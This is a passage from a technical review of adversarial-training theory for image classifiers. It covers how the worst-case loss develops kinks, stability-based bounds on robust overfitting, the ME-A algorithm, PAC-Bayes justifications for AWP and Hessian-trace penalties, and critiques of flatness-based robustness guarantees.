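Consider again a classifier with one weight θ and a single input x = 1, now with label +1 and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−θx)). With respect to θ, this loss has slope −x / (1 + exp(θx)) and curvature of at most 0.25, so the ordinary loss is gradient-smooth with C = 0.25.

Now suppose an attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.1. The loss falls as θx rises, so the attacker chooses x = 0.9 when θ is positive and x = 1.1 when θ is negative. At θ = 0 the slope is −x/2, which gives −0.55 just to the left of zero and −0.45 just to the right. The curves for x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 are both smooth, but the adversarial loss is the higher of the two at each θ, so it has a kink where they cross. The slope changes by 0.1 between points arbitrarily close together, so no constant C is large enough, as in the earlier example with ε = 0.6.

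The jump in slope equals ε in this example. Liu and colleagues proved a general limit on such jumps. They assume that the weight gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most L_θ per unit change in the weights and at most L_z per unit change in the input. Let h(θ) be the adversarial loss on one example, and let z₁ and z₂ be the worst inputs for the weights θ₁ and θ₂. Adding and subtracting the gradient at θ₂ and z₁ gives

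‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ₁; z₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₂; z₁)‖ + ‖∇ℓ(θ₂; z₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₂; z₂)‖

≤ L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L_z‖z₁ − z₂‖

≤ L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2L_zε.

The last line holds because both worst inputs lie within ε of the same image, so they are at most 2ε apart. The term 2L_zε does not shrink as the weights get closer. In the one-weight example, the gradient near θ = 0 changes with x at a rate of ½, so this term is 2 × ½ × 0.1 = 0.1, which equals the size of the jump.

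### When the attack jumps

The lemma's upper bound allows the gradient to jump but does not prove that it does, and Kanai and colleagues criticise the lemma for ignoring how the worst input depends on the weights. If the worst input moves at most C times as far as the weights do, the adversarial loss is gradient-smooth with constant L_θ + C·L_z, so a kink can occur only where the worst input jumps.

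Whether the worst perturbation jumps depends partly on the shape of the budget. For a linear classifier under an ℓ2 budget, this perturbation has length ε and lies along the weight vector, in the direction that lowers the correct label's score. Its direction changes gradually as the weights change, so the loss is gradient-smooth on any region bounded away from θ = 0. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every pixel moves by the full ε in a direction set by the sign of its weight. A pixel's perturbation stays constant until its weight changes sign, then jumps by 2ε. Between these jumps, the adversarial loss is as smooth as the ordinary loss.

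Kanai and colleagues' bound for a peak inside the budget implies that a deep network's adversarial loss is locally smooth as long as the attack follows that peak. They could extend this result to peaks on the boundary of an ℓ2 budget, but the proof fails for an ℓ∞ budget because of its corners. Kinks can appear even under an ℓ2 budget, because the loss may have several peaks within the budget and a small change in the weights can change which one is highest.

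If kinks cause robust overfitting, ℓ∞ training should overfit more than ℓ2 training. Rice and colleagues did find smaller drops under ℓ2, but their ℓ2 budget was also smaller, and the weaker attack may explain the difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

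Kanai and colleagues also tried to remove the kinks, using the optimiser Entropy-SGD. It replaces the loss at θ with a kind of average over nearby weights:

−log ∫ exp( −ρ(θ′) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖² ) dθ′.

This averaged loss provably has a smooth gradient on any bounded region, even if ρ has kinks. With early stopping, Entropy-SGD raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 48.0% to 49.2% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and from 53.1% to 59.1% on SVHN under PGD. Robustness was lower than with plain AT on the training set but higher on the test set. This result can't show that removing the kinks caused the improvement, because Entropy-SGD also finds flat solutions, which could explain it.

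### Sharpening without kinks

For a linear classifier under an ℓ2 budget, the adversarial loss has no kinks away from θ = 0. Yamada and colleagues proved that the term ε‖θ‖, which the attack adds, still sharpens this loss. For each example, this term adds curvature σε/‖θ‖ in every direction perpendicular to θ, where σ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class under attack.

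The theorem assumes that the loss on every example is at a minimum, where σ = ½. The largest eigenvalue is then ε/(2‖θ‖), which grows with ε if the weight norm stays the same. This assumption is more restrictive than it sounds, because at finite weights the gradient for an example vanishes only if x = yεθ/‖θ‖. The attack then moves the input exactly to zero, which removes all information about its class. The general formula, σε/‖θ‖, is more useful because it shows that the attack adds curvature at any nonzero θ. In an experiment on handwritten zeros and ones, the top three eigenvalues rose almost in proportion to ε.

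This sharpening did not produce a generalisation gap. For ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 1, robust accuracy was at least as high on the test digits as on the training digits. A gap did appear when Yamada and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks under ℓ∞ budgets.

| Budget ε | Robust generalisation gap, CIFAR-10 (points) | Robust generalisation gap, SVHN (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 4/255 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
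| 8/255 | 12.8 | 19.1 |
| 12/255 | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| 16/255 | 22.0 | 31.3 |

Sharpening alone is not enough to create a gap, at least on the digits, where the classifier withstands more than 99% of attacks. On the harder datasets, sharpness and the gap rise together, but the task also gets harder.

### Effects on optimisation

Liu and colleagues mainly studied why adversarial training converges slowly. They tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through its first 2,000 weight updates. With larger perturbation budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their starting values, and training error fell more slowly. In the extreme case, a network can get stuck giving the same output for every image. This can happen when all the ReLU units in a layer output zero, which makes the network completely insensitive to perturbations and blocks the gradient to earlier layers.

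The pattern reversed over the last 2,000 updates. Gradients were close to zero after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they were larger for larger ε, so the weights were still fluctuating. By a theorem in the same paper, with a suitably small fixed learning rate and enough steps, the probability of a gradient larger than γεL_z is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for γ of at least 2. This bound is one third at γ = 4 but 1 at γ = 2, so the theorem neither rules out persistent gradients of up to 2εL_z nor proves that they occur.

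Their remedy was to warm up the budget by raising ε gradually from 0 to its target. For a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs, a linear warm-up reduced final robust error under PGD from 55.0% to 53.5%. For a VGG network, it made almost no difference to robust error (56.2% and 56.1%) but cut clean error from 28.3% to 23.6%. Liu and colleagues also restarted the learning rate twice and combined the predictions of three saved models, one from the end of each period. This reduced the ResNet-18's robust error to 49.0% without warm-up, and adding warm-up lowered it only to 48.6%.

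These experiments don't test whether kinks explain robust overfitting, because they compare final models without measuring the drop from the best checkpoint. Also, a surface that is hard to optimise should keep the training loss high, but in robust overfitting the training loss keeps falling. So a theory based on kinks has to explain why they would widen the gap between training and test loss.

### From kinks to a growing generalisation gap

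Uniform stability offers a possible explanation. Suppose two training sets S and S′ of n examples differ in a single example, and an algorithm A trains one network on each. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant κ if, for every such pair and every test example z,

E[ h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z) ] ≤ κ,

where the expectation is over the random choices made in training. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that the expected gap between test and training loss is then at most κ. A test example is one that could have been in the training set but wasn't. Swapping it in turns its test loss into a training loss, and stability limits the difference that one swap can make.

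They applied this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using randomly chosen examples. If the loss is convex, with a smooth gradient and slope at most L, then after T steps at learning rate α the two networks' weights differ by at most about LαT/n. This bound shrinks as the dataset grows, which is consistent with ordinary training generalising well.

The proof fails if the loss has kinks. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) therefore analysed adversarial training with a bound of order Lα√T + LαT/n, which Bassily and colleagues had proved for convex losses with kinks. The first term does not shrink as the dataset size n grows, so the bound allows for a large gap even on a large dataset. But the bound doesn't contain the perturbation budget ε, so it is the same for a budget of 16/255 as for one close to zero, where adversarial training is almost ordinary training.

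Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, brought ε into the bound through the lemma of Liu and colleagues. They define a loss as approximately smooth if

‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η,

which holds for the adversarial loss with η = 2L_zε. Their proof follows two runs of SGD, one on S and one on S′, from the same starting weights and with the same random choices. Let δₜ be the distance between the two sets of weights after t steps, and let αₜ be the learning rate, which must not exceed 1/L_θ.

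1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example that the two datasets share. If the loss were convex with a smooth gradient, the step could not move the weights further apart. Under approximate smoothness, the distance can grow by at most αₜη.
2. With probability 1/n, they pick the example that differs. Each run moves by at most αₜL, so the distance grows by at most 2αₜL.
3. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ E[δₜ] + αₜ(η + 2L/n).
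4. The distance starts at zero, so adding up the steps gives E[δ_T] ≤ (η + 2L/n) Σαₜ.
5. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between the weights, so the gap between test and training loss is at most L(η + 2L/n) Σαₜ.

The one-weight example shows how a kink separates two runs that use the same data. Suppose their weights are −0.001 and 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss has slope −0.55 at the left-hand weight, which moves to 0.054, and slope −0.45 at the right-hand weight, which moves to 0.046. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.008. On the ordinary loss, both weights would move by about 0.05 and end very slightly closer together.

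If we set L = L_z = 1 for illustration, with ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000 (the number of training images in CIFAR-10), then η is 0.063 and 2L/n is 0.00004. The ε term is therefore about 1,570 times the sample term, which is the only one of the two present in ordinary training.

Xiao and colleagues derive robust overfitting by adding the optimisation error, which measures how far the training loss is above its minimum. With a fixed learning rate, the total is at most

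LηαT + 2L²αT/n + R²/(αT) + L²α,

where R is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Longer training reduces the third term but increases the first two, so the total falls and then rises. It is lowest at

T* = R / ( α√(Lη + 2L²/n) ).

With the same illustrative numbers, the best stopping time is about 40 times as long for ordinary training as for adversarial training. The formula also predicts that cutting ε to a quarter should roughly double the best stopping time.

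If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, the gap is at most Lη/γ + 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts. Kinks can then cause a lasting gap, but not one that keeps growing. For non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, Xiao and colleagues again get an ε term that grows with T. Their proof requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to 1/t, whereas most experiments lower it in steps.

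### What the bound can and cannot show

A large upper bound doesn't imply that the gap itself is large. Xiao and colleagues partly address this with a lower bound. They construct a loss and two datasets, differing in one example, for which the distance between the trained weights grows at least in proportion to ηα√T + LαT/n. In one run, the weights stay at zero, where the loss is flat. In the other, the differing example moves the weights onto a kinked part of the surface, and each later step moves them by αη along a new coordinate. Because these steps are perpendicular, the distance after T of them is αη√T.

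This proves that kinks can make SGD unstable, but only for an artificial piecewise-linear loss with at least as many weights as training steps. It also concerns the distance between two sets of weights, which can be far apart and still have the same test loss.

For realistic networks, the upper bound soon becomes too large to be informative. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps with batches of 128 images. At a learning rate of 0.1 and L = L_z = 1, the bound reaches about 2.5 after one epoch, which is above the loss of 2.3 from uniform guessing. The older bound is also tighter for most of training. Ignoring constant factors, ηαT is larger than Lα√T once T exceeds (L/η)², which is about 250 steps here. After that, the best available upper bound no longer depends on ε.

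The timing of the bound's growth is also a problem. Xiao and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule as Rice and colleagues, with tenfold cuts at epochs 100 and 150. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates, so about 95% of its growth comes before the first cut. Robust overfitting begins around that cut, just as the bound's growth slows tenfold. The low learning rates that seem to bring on the decline should, according to the theory, make training more stable.

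To match the theory more closely, Xiao and colleagues also trained with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Test robustness declined faster with larger budgets. The decline was close to linear in T for small budgets and closer to √T for large ones, and the paper leaves this difference as an open question. Wei and colleagues saw the same dependence on ε, so it appears to be real. Any theory in which stronger attacks make the training data harder to fit without memorisation would also predict it.

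A later simulation shows that this pattern can arise without kinks. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) extended the bound to training on several computers, or agents, that each hold part of the data and regularly average their weights with their neighbours'. They trained logistic regression on synthetic data under an ℓ2 budget, with ten agents and ten examples per agent. The robust generalisation gap grew with both ε and T, as the bound allows. But the adversarial loss for this model has no kink except at zero weights, so kinks are unlikely to explain the growth. The gap was also smaller when all the agents were connected than when they were isolated, which the bound does not capture.

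Another problem with the bound is that its ε term does not depend on n, so the bound grows with T even with infinitely many training images. This is partly an artefact of the proof. If SGD uses one image per step and there are more images than steps, most images never influence the weights, and the network's expected loss on them is the same as on new data. For a loss between 0 and B, the expected gap is then at most BT/n, which vanishes as n grows, for any ε. The proof does not capture this because it adds αη at every step, even before the runs reach the example that differs, when their weights are still identical.

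That correction matters less when training passes over the same images 200 times, but a fixed ε term also conflicts with Rice and colleagues' finding that extra images largely removed the decline. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply that poor robust generalisation has two parts: robust overfitting, which they attribute to the ε term, and a shortage of data, which they attribute to the sample term. They argue that extra images reduce only the shortage. On this view, extra images should raise test robustness throughout training but leave the late decline in place.

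Another difficulty is that the theory assumes the ordinary loss has a smooth gradient. ReLU networks violate this assumption because each unit has a kink, yet they seldom overfit badly in ordinary training, so kinks alone can't be enough to cause bad overfitting. Xiao and colleagues (2022) reply that very wide networks are known to be nearly smooth in a weaker sense, which they say helps to justify the assumption. Liu and colleagues argue that the possible change in gradient still grows with ε in ReLU networks. Both arguments make it plausible that the attack adds irregularity, but neither shows that the added kinks affect generalisation more than the existing ones.

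*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that uniform stability also does not depend on the data distribution, because its definition covers every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. Two datasets of equal size with the same constants L and L_z get the same bound, even if one is much easier to learn.

Other recent papers use the theory without settling whether it is right. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, uses approximate smoothness to compare training methods. Its version of the one-step lemma adds η where Xiao and colleagues add αη, which makes the extra term 100 times larger at a learning rate of 0.01. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists stability as one of several current explanations of robust generalisation, alongside others that concern the expressive power of networks and which adversarial examples drive the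 overfitting.

### An algorithm without the ε term

If kinks cause robust overfitting by making SGD unstable, an algorithm that stays stable despite them should prevent it. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues designed such an algorithm, Moreau envelope-A (ME-A). The "A" stands for whichever basic optimiser it uses, which is SGD in their experiments. ME-A keeps a second copy of the weights, u, as an anchor and minimises

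(1/n) Σ h(θ; zᵢ) + (p/2)‖θ − u‖²

over both θ and u. It alternates between two updates:

1. With u fixed, run SGD on θ. The penalty keeps θ close to the anchor.
2. Move the anchor part of the way towards the new weights, u ← τu + (1 − τ)θ, with τ between 0 and 1.

The penalty does not change the best solution, because setting u = θ makes it zero. But it makes the problem in θ strongly convex if p is larger than l, the greatest downward curvature of the loss. The attack does not increase l, because taking a maximum creates only kinks that bend upwards, like the rise in slope from −0.55 to −0.45. Replacing one training example then moves the exact solution for θ by at most 2L/(n(p − l)), with no ε term. As a function of u, the minimum over θ has a smooth gradient even though h has kinks, so the updates to u are also stable. The resulting bound on the gap is of order T^q/n with q below 1, compared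 with T^qε + T^q/n for SGD.

This guarantee requires a very accurate solution for θ in each round. By the paper's count, that takes SGD on the order of n² steps, or about 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. A normal run of 200 epochs processes only 10 million images. The practical version of ME-A runs SGD for about an epoch between anchor updates, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

In the paper's plots for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy nevertheless levels off under ME-A, whereas under SGD it falls from around epoch 100. The paper doesn't tabulate best and last robust accuracy, so the size of the remaining drop is unclear. It reports a single AutoAttack accuracy for each method, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

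| Training loss | Extra unlabelled images | SGD (%) | ME-A (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | No | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
| Plain AT | Yes | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | No | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| TRADES | Yes | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

The gain from ME-A is nearly the same with and without extra images. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for their separation of robust overfitting from a shortage of data. The support is only indirect, because two remedies can have additive effects on accuracy without acting on the two terms of a bound. The theory also doesn't explain why the gain is about four times as large for TRADES as for plain AT, since both losses contain a maximum.

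A simpler example in the same paper is also hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues used SGD with a kinked loss to fit the centre of a ten-dimensional Gaussian, and report that the generalisation gap did not approach zero even with 100,000 samples. With so few dimensions, the average loss over that many samples should be close to the true loss at every reasonable setting of the weights. The remaining difference may therefore be optimisation error, which would not be evidence about generalisation.

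The benefit of ME-A seems to come from averaging the weights slowly, and not from the penalty that removes the ε term in the theory. If p is zero, the penalty vanishes and the algorithm becomes ordinary weight averaging, for which the paper has no stability guarantee. Robust accuracy with TRADES was 63.2% in that case and 62.4% to 63.9% for eleven values of p from 0.00001 to 100,000. The averaging rate τ had a much larger effect. Robust accuracy rose from 56.9% at τ = 0 to 63.2% at τ = 0.995. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their analysis may explain weight averaging as the limit where p approaches zero, but for a non-convex loss the guarantee requires p to be larger than l, which rules out that limit.

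## Theory: what flatness can guarantee

Stability theory analyses the training process step by step. Another body of theory starts from a trained network and derives two kinds of guarantee from the flatness of its loss. A generalisation guarantee bounds the gap between training loss and test loss. A local robustness guarantee bounds how far an attacker can raise the loss on a single image, and doesn't compare training images with test images.

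### The PAC-Bayes bound behind AWP

The generalisation guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which bounds the test error of a network whose weights contain random noise. The theory compares two probability distributions over the weights: a prior, which must be chosen before looking at the training data, and a posterior, which here is the trained weights θ plus Gaussian noise u. A flat minimum tolerates a lot of noise, so the weights did not have to be set precisely and can store less detail about individual training images.

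*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses this theory to justify AWP. Let R be the adversarial error rate on new data and ρ the rate on the n training images, so that both lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − τ over the choice of training images,

E[ R(θ + u) ] ≤ ρ(θ) + { E[ ρ(θ + u) ] − ρ(θ) } + 4√( (KL + ln(2n/τ)) / n ).

The term in braces is the expected rise in error under weight noise, which is average-case flatness measured on the training images. The last term is the complexity term, in which KL measures how far the posterior is from the prior.

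Wu and colleagues use a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with the same variance σ² in every direction as the noise. KL then equals ‖θ‖²/2σ². If the noise is proportional to the weights, with σ = a‖θ‖, this becomes 1/(2a²), which is the same for every network. Two networks can then differ only in training error and flatness. (Strictly, the prior may not depend on the trained weights, as it does here through ‖θ‖, but a standard correction fixes this at little cost.)

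AWP doesn't minimise the expected rise under random noise, however. The argument gets from one to the other through the inequality

E[ ρ(θ + u) ] ≤ max ρ(θ + u),

which replaces the average over random perturbations with the single most damaging one. The inequality is true if the maximum covers every perturbation that the noise might produce, but AWP searches a much smaller region.

In a network with D weights, the noise has a length of about σ√D. Let ξ be the ratio of this length to the length of θ, so KL = D/(2ξ²). With ten million weights and 50,000 training images, the complexity term is then about 40/ξ. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ξ is above 40, and noise that large relative to the weights destroys the network. At ξ = 1, where random noise starts to clearly raise the adversarial loss, the complexity term is 40. AWP searches within 0.5% or 1% of each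 layer's size, and for noise that fits inside a 0.5% region the term is about 8,000. The paper gives KL as 1/(2a) instead of 1/(2a²), which would put the complexity term at about 0.7 for ξ = 1 and make the bound look much more useful than it is.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain why AWP works. Flatness may still track the gap, but this bound can't prove that it does for networks of realistic size. Wu and colleagues' comparison also fits the theory poorly. The bound uses random noise, but training with that kind of noise hardly improved test robustness at any noise level they tried.

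### A penalty on the trace of the Hessian

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, describe AWP as only loosely connected to the bound. They set out to minimise a bound directly, and chose a version without the awkward square root:

E[ R(θ + u) ] ≤ E[ ρ(θ + u) ] + KL/β + C.

Here R and ρ are losses, β is a constant usually proportional to the number of training images, and C doesn't depend on the posterior. Each weight can have its own noise variance σᵢ², while the prior has the same variance σ₀² for every weight. The derivation has four steps.

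1. Noise with mean zero cancels the slope of the loss on average, so to second order it raises the loss by ½ Σ σᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i.
2. The KL term penalises noise that differs from the prior's, and it penalises large weights.
3. The best compromise is 1/σᵢ² = 1/σ₀² + βHᵢᵢ. With σ₀² = 0.001 and β = 50,000, a weight with no curvature gets a noise variance of 0.001, and a weight with curvature 0.1 gets a sixth of that.
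4. Substituting this noise back into the bound, and dropping terms of order σ₀⁴, leaves an objective that depends only on θ:

ρ(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2βσ₀²) + (σ₀²/2) tr(H) + C.

The second term is ordinary weight decay, and the third penalises the trace of the Hessian, in which negative curvatures could in principle cancel positive ones. Wang and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was much larger in magnitude than the most negative ones, and that the spread of eigenvalues narrowed as the trace fell.

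The derivation assumes the adversarial loss is smooth, which is doubtful because the loss has kinks. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) derives a related bound for ordinary training and reports that it matches the scale of the gaps seen in practice. That proof assumes the Hessian changes at a limited rate as the weights change. This assumption fails at a kink, so the bound doesn't carry over directly to the adversarial loss.

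Computing the trace for a whole network during training is too expensive, so Wang and colleagues penalise it for the top layer only, where it has an exact formula. For an attacked image x′ it is

‖f(x′)‖² · Σ sⱼ(1 − sⱼ),

where f(x′) is the list of features that enters the top layer and sⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. They argue that this also flattens the layers below. On a toy problem with 500 training points and a three-layer network, penalising the top layer reduced the trace of the full Hessian almost as much, after epoch 60, as penalising every layer. They also prove that in a ReLU network without attention, a curvature factor for each layer is at most the factor for the layer above multiplied by the square of a weight norm.

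Their main experiments use Vision Transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them through attention. The proof doesn't cover these networks. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the larger of their two pure transformers, with plain AT as the training loss. SWA averages the weights over training. S2O, from *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (2022), starts from a PAC-Bayes bound with correlated weight noise and penalises an estimate of the correlations.

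| Method | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 (%) | ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 60.8 | 31.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| SWA | 61.7 | 31.7 | 44.3 | 43.8 |
| S2O | 60.2 | 31.7 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| AWP | 62.4 | 32.6 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Trace penalty | 61.7 | 32.8 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

Wang and colleagues put the standard error at up to 0.5 points on the CIFAR datasets, so most of the differences there are too small to interpret. On ImageNet, the gain of 4.7 points under the ℓ∞ budget is clear. With TRADES, the penalty raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 40.9% to 48.9% but cut clean accuracy from 77.8% to 70.1%. Lowering the weight that TRADES gives to robustness raised clean accuracy to 78.7%, with robust accuracy at 46.7%. In a test on CIFAR-10, the penalty slowed training only slightly, from 5.5 to 5.2 images per second on each chip, compared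 with 3.7 for AWP.

These results show that the penalty is useful, but they provide little evidence about robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues report one accuracy per method, not how much accuracy drops from the best checkpoint to the last. They also started from networks pretrained on a large image collection and added a million synthetic images to each CIFAR dataset, and extra data reduces the drop by itself. The penalty's formula doesn't identify the mechanism either, because a network can lower the penalty by shrinking its features or by becoming more confident on the attacked training images, without any change in the lower layers.

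### From weight perturbations to image perturbations

The local robustness guarantee rests on a different idea, that changing the image can have the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose a linear classifier computes its class scores as wx. For any change δ to the image, let V = wδxᵀ/‖x‖². Then

w(x + δ) = (w + V)x,

and V is no larger relative to w than δ is relative to x. With a single weight of 2 and an input of 1, for example, raising the input to 1.1 has the same effect as raising the weight to 2.2. If the loss barely changes when the weights move by 10%, it barely changes when the input does.

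However, V depends on the image. Flatness of the average loss limits the damage from applying the same weight change to every image, but an attacker can choose a different change for each image. The argument therefore requires the loss on each image to be flat.

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova et al., 2025) extends the idea to deep networks by splitting the network in two. A feature extractor φ turns the image into m features, and a final weight matrix w turns those into scores for k classes. If changing the image by any distance δ changes the feature vector by at most Lδ, and the feature vector has length at least r, then the image change is equivalent to a relative change of at most Lδ/r in w.

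They measure flatness by relative sharpness, the squared norm of w times the trace of the Hessian for that layer. For the cross-entropy loss on a single image, this has a closed form:

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²,

where ŷⱼ is the probability given to class j. The last two factors are the same as in Wang and colleagues' penalty for plain AT, except that κ can be computed on any image, attacked or not. Multiplying by ‖w‖² removes the dependence on how scale is divided between φ and w.

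A second-order expansion of the loss around the image then gives the guarantee. If every image has length at most 1 and the network is at a minimum of the loss, an image change of length at most δ raises the loss by at most

(L²δ²/2r²) · κ + (L⁶δ³/24r³) · km.

Lowering κ shrinks only the first term. The second comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how quickly the curvature changes between the original image and the attacked one. Even with κ = 0, the bound guarantees that the loss rises by at most a tolerance t only within a radius of (r/L²)(24t/km)^⅓. With ten classes, 512 features, r = 1, L = 10 and t = 0.1, that radius is about 0.0008. On the same scale, the usual ℓ2 budget of 128/255 for CIFAR-10 is about 0.009. The guarantee is only local because flatness at the image doesn't rule out a steep rise further away.

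### Flat and confidently wrong

The formula for κ doesn't include the correct label. The table shows the consequences for a two-class network with ‖w‖² = 10 and Σφᵢ² = 4.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (unsure) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 (confident and right) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 (confident and wrong) | 4.61 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

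The loss has the same curvature at a confident mistake as at an equally confident correct answer, about 1/25 of its curvature at an even guess. When the network is confidently wrong, the loss is steep but almost linear in the class scores, so it counts as flat under κ, which measures only curvature.

Walter and colleagues observed this along real attacks. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with standard training and measured κ at each step of a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, κ first rose, peaked where the predicted label changed, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. They call the flat region beyond the decision boundary the "uncanny valley". In one of these networks, a simple threshold on κ separated clean images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy, but the loss was flatter around the attacked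 images.

In another experiment they multiplied w by a constant s after training. This changes only the network's confidence, so its true robustness to misclassification stays the same. Larger values of s made κ smaller, because the confidence factor shrinks exponentially and ‖w‖² grows only with the square of s. Under a weak attack, the loss then stayed almost constant over a longer distance before rising abruptly. The standard PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0% with s = 1 but left it at 93% with s = 100, as high as on clean images. But adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the scaled versions every time. The scaling had flattened the loss so much that PGD could no longer find a useful gradient, an effect known as gradient masking.

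Most of these experiments used ordinary networks, but in an appendix Walter and colleagues repeated the scaling test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The flat stretches around images were about 20 times as wide as in the ordinary network. This more robust network was nevertheless sharper, with a Hessian trace of 1.0 compared with 0.6, which they attribute to its lower confidence.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial training more fully in *The Uncanny Valley*, an earlier version of the work. They trained Wide ResNets with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with larger ones. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 12/255, κ peaked later in the attack for networks trained with larger budgets, and for those trained above 5/255 the attack was still in a sharp region when it ended. A 50-step attack with a budget of 24/255 reached flat regions in adversarially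 trained networks, though not in all. Adversarial training seems to push the uncanny valley further from the image without removing it.

### The missing slope

The proof of the guarantee has a gap. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that the expansion of the loss also has a first-order term, which depends on the slope. Walter and colleagues drop this term because the network is at a minimum, but at a minimum of the average loss, only the average slope has to be zero. The slopes for individual images can cancel out without any of them being zero, and with cross-entropy, no finite weights make the slope for a single image exactly zero unless all its features are zero.

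Opazo's counterexample has one feature, x, and two classes. All three training examples have x = 1, but two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so the best classifier gives class 1 a probability of ⅔. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class 1 example by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows. For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies every change in x up to 0.03, but a change of 0.01 already raises the loss by more than the tolerance.

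The repaired bound keeps the slope. If the feature vector changes by d, the loss rises by at most

‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + (M²/8) · ‖d‖²,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and M is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. In the counterexample this allows a rise of 0.002317, against an actual rise of 0.002316. The bound holds at any distance and doesn't require the network to be at a minimum. It applies to features, though, so turning it into a guarantee for images still requires a value for L.

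The omission also matters in trained networks. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo moved the features of 2,048 test images in the direction that increases the loss fastest. For moves of up to 0.3% of the feature length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. At 0.1%, the omitted slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term. The repaired bound is tight only for small moves. It was typically 4% above the actual rise for moves of 0.001%, but 38 times the actual rise for moves of 1%.

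Another objection to κ is that adding the same vector to every class's weights changes ‖w‖², and can make κ arbitrarily large, without changing any of the probabilities. This is another version of the rescaling problem, and subtracting the average weight vector from each class solves it. It may not matter much for comparisons between similar networks. In Opazo's ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, κ started 10% to 12% above its corrected value and moved towards it as weight decay took effect. The missing slope is the more serious problem, but neither objection affects the finding that attacks end in flat regions.

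### Which guarantee applies to a drop during training

The local guarantee applies to training and test images in the same way, so it can't explain why robustness rises on the training set and falls on the test set during robust overfitting. κ is also a poor indicator of the drop in test robustness, because it depends on the network's confidence. If a network becomes more confident late in training, κ tends to fall on both the test images it gets wrong and those it gets right, so the measure could improve while test robustness declines. Walter and colleagues did not compare best and last checkpoints, so their work doesn't establish whether this happens.

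The PAC-Bayes guarantee bounds the gap between training and test loss, which is the relevant quantity for robust overfitting. But the versions behind AWP and the trace penalty describe a single trained network. For such a bound to explain the drop in robust test accuracy partway through training, at least one of its terms must grow between the best checkpoint and the last.

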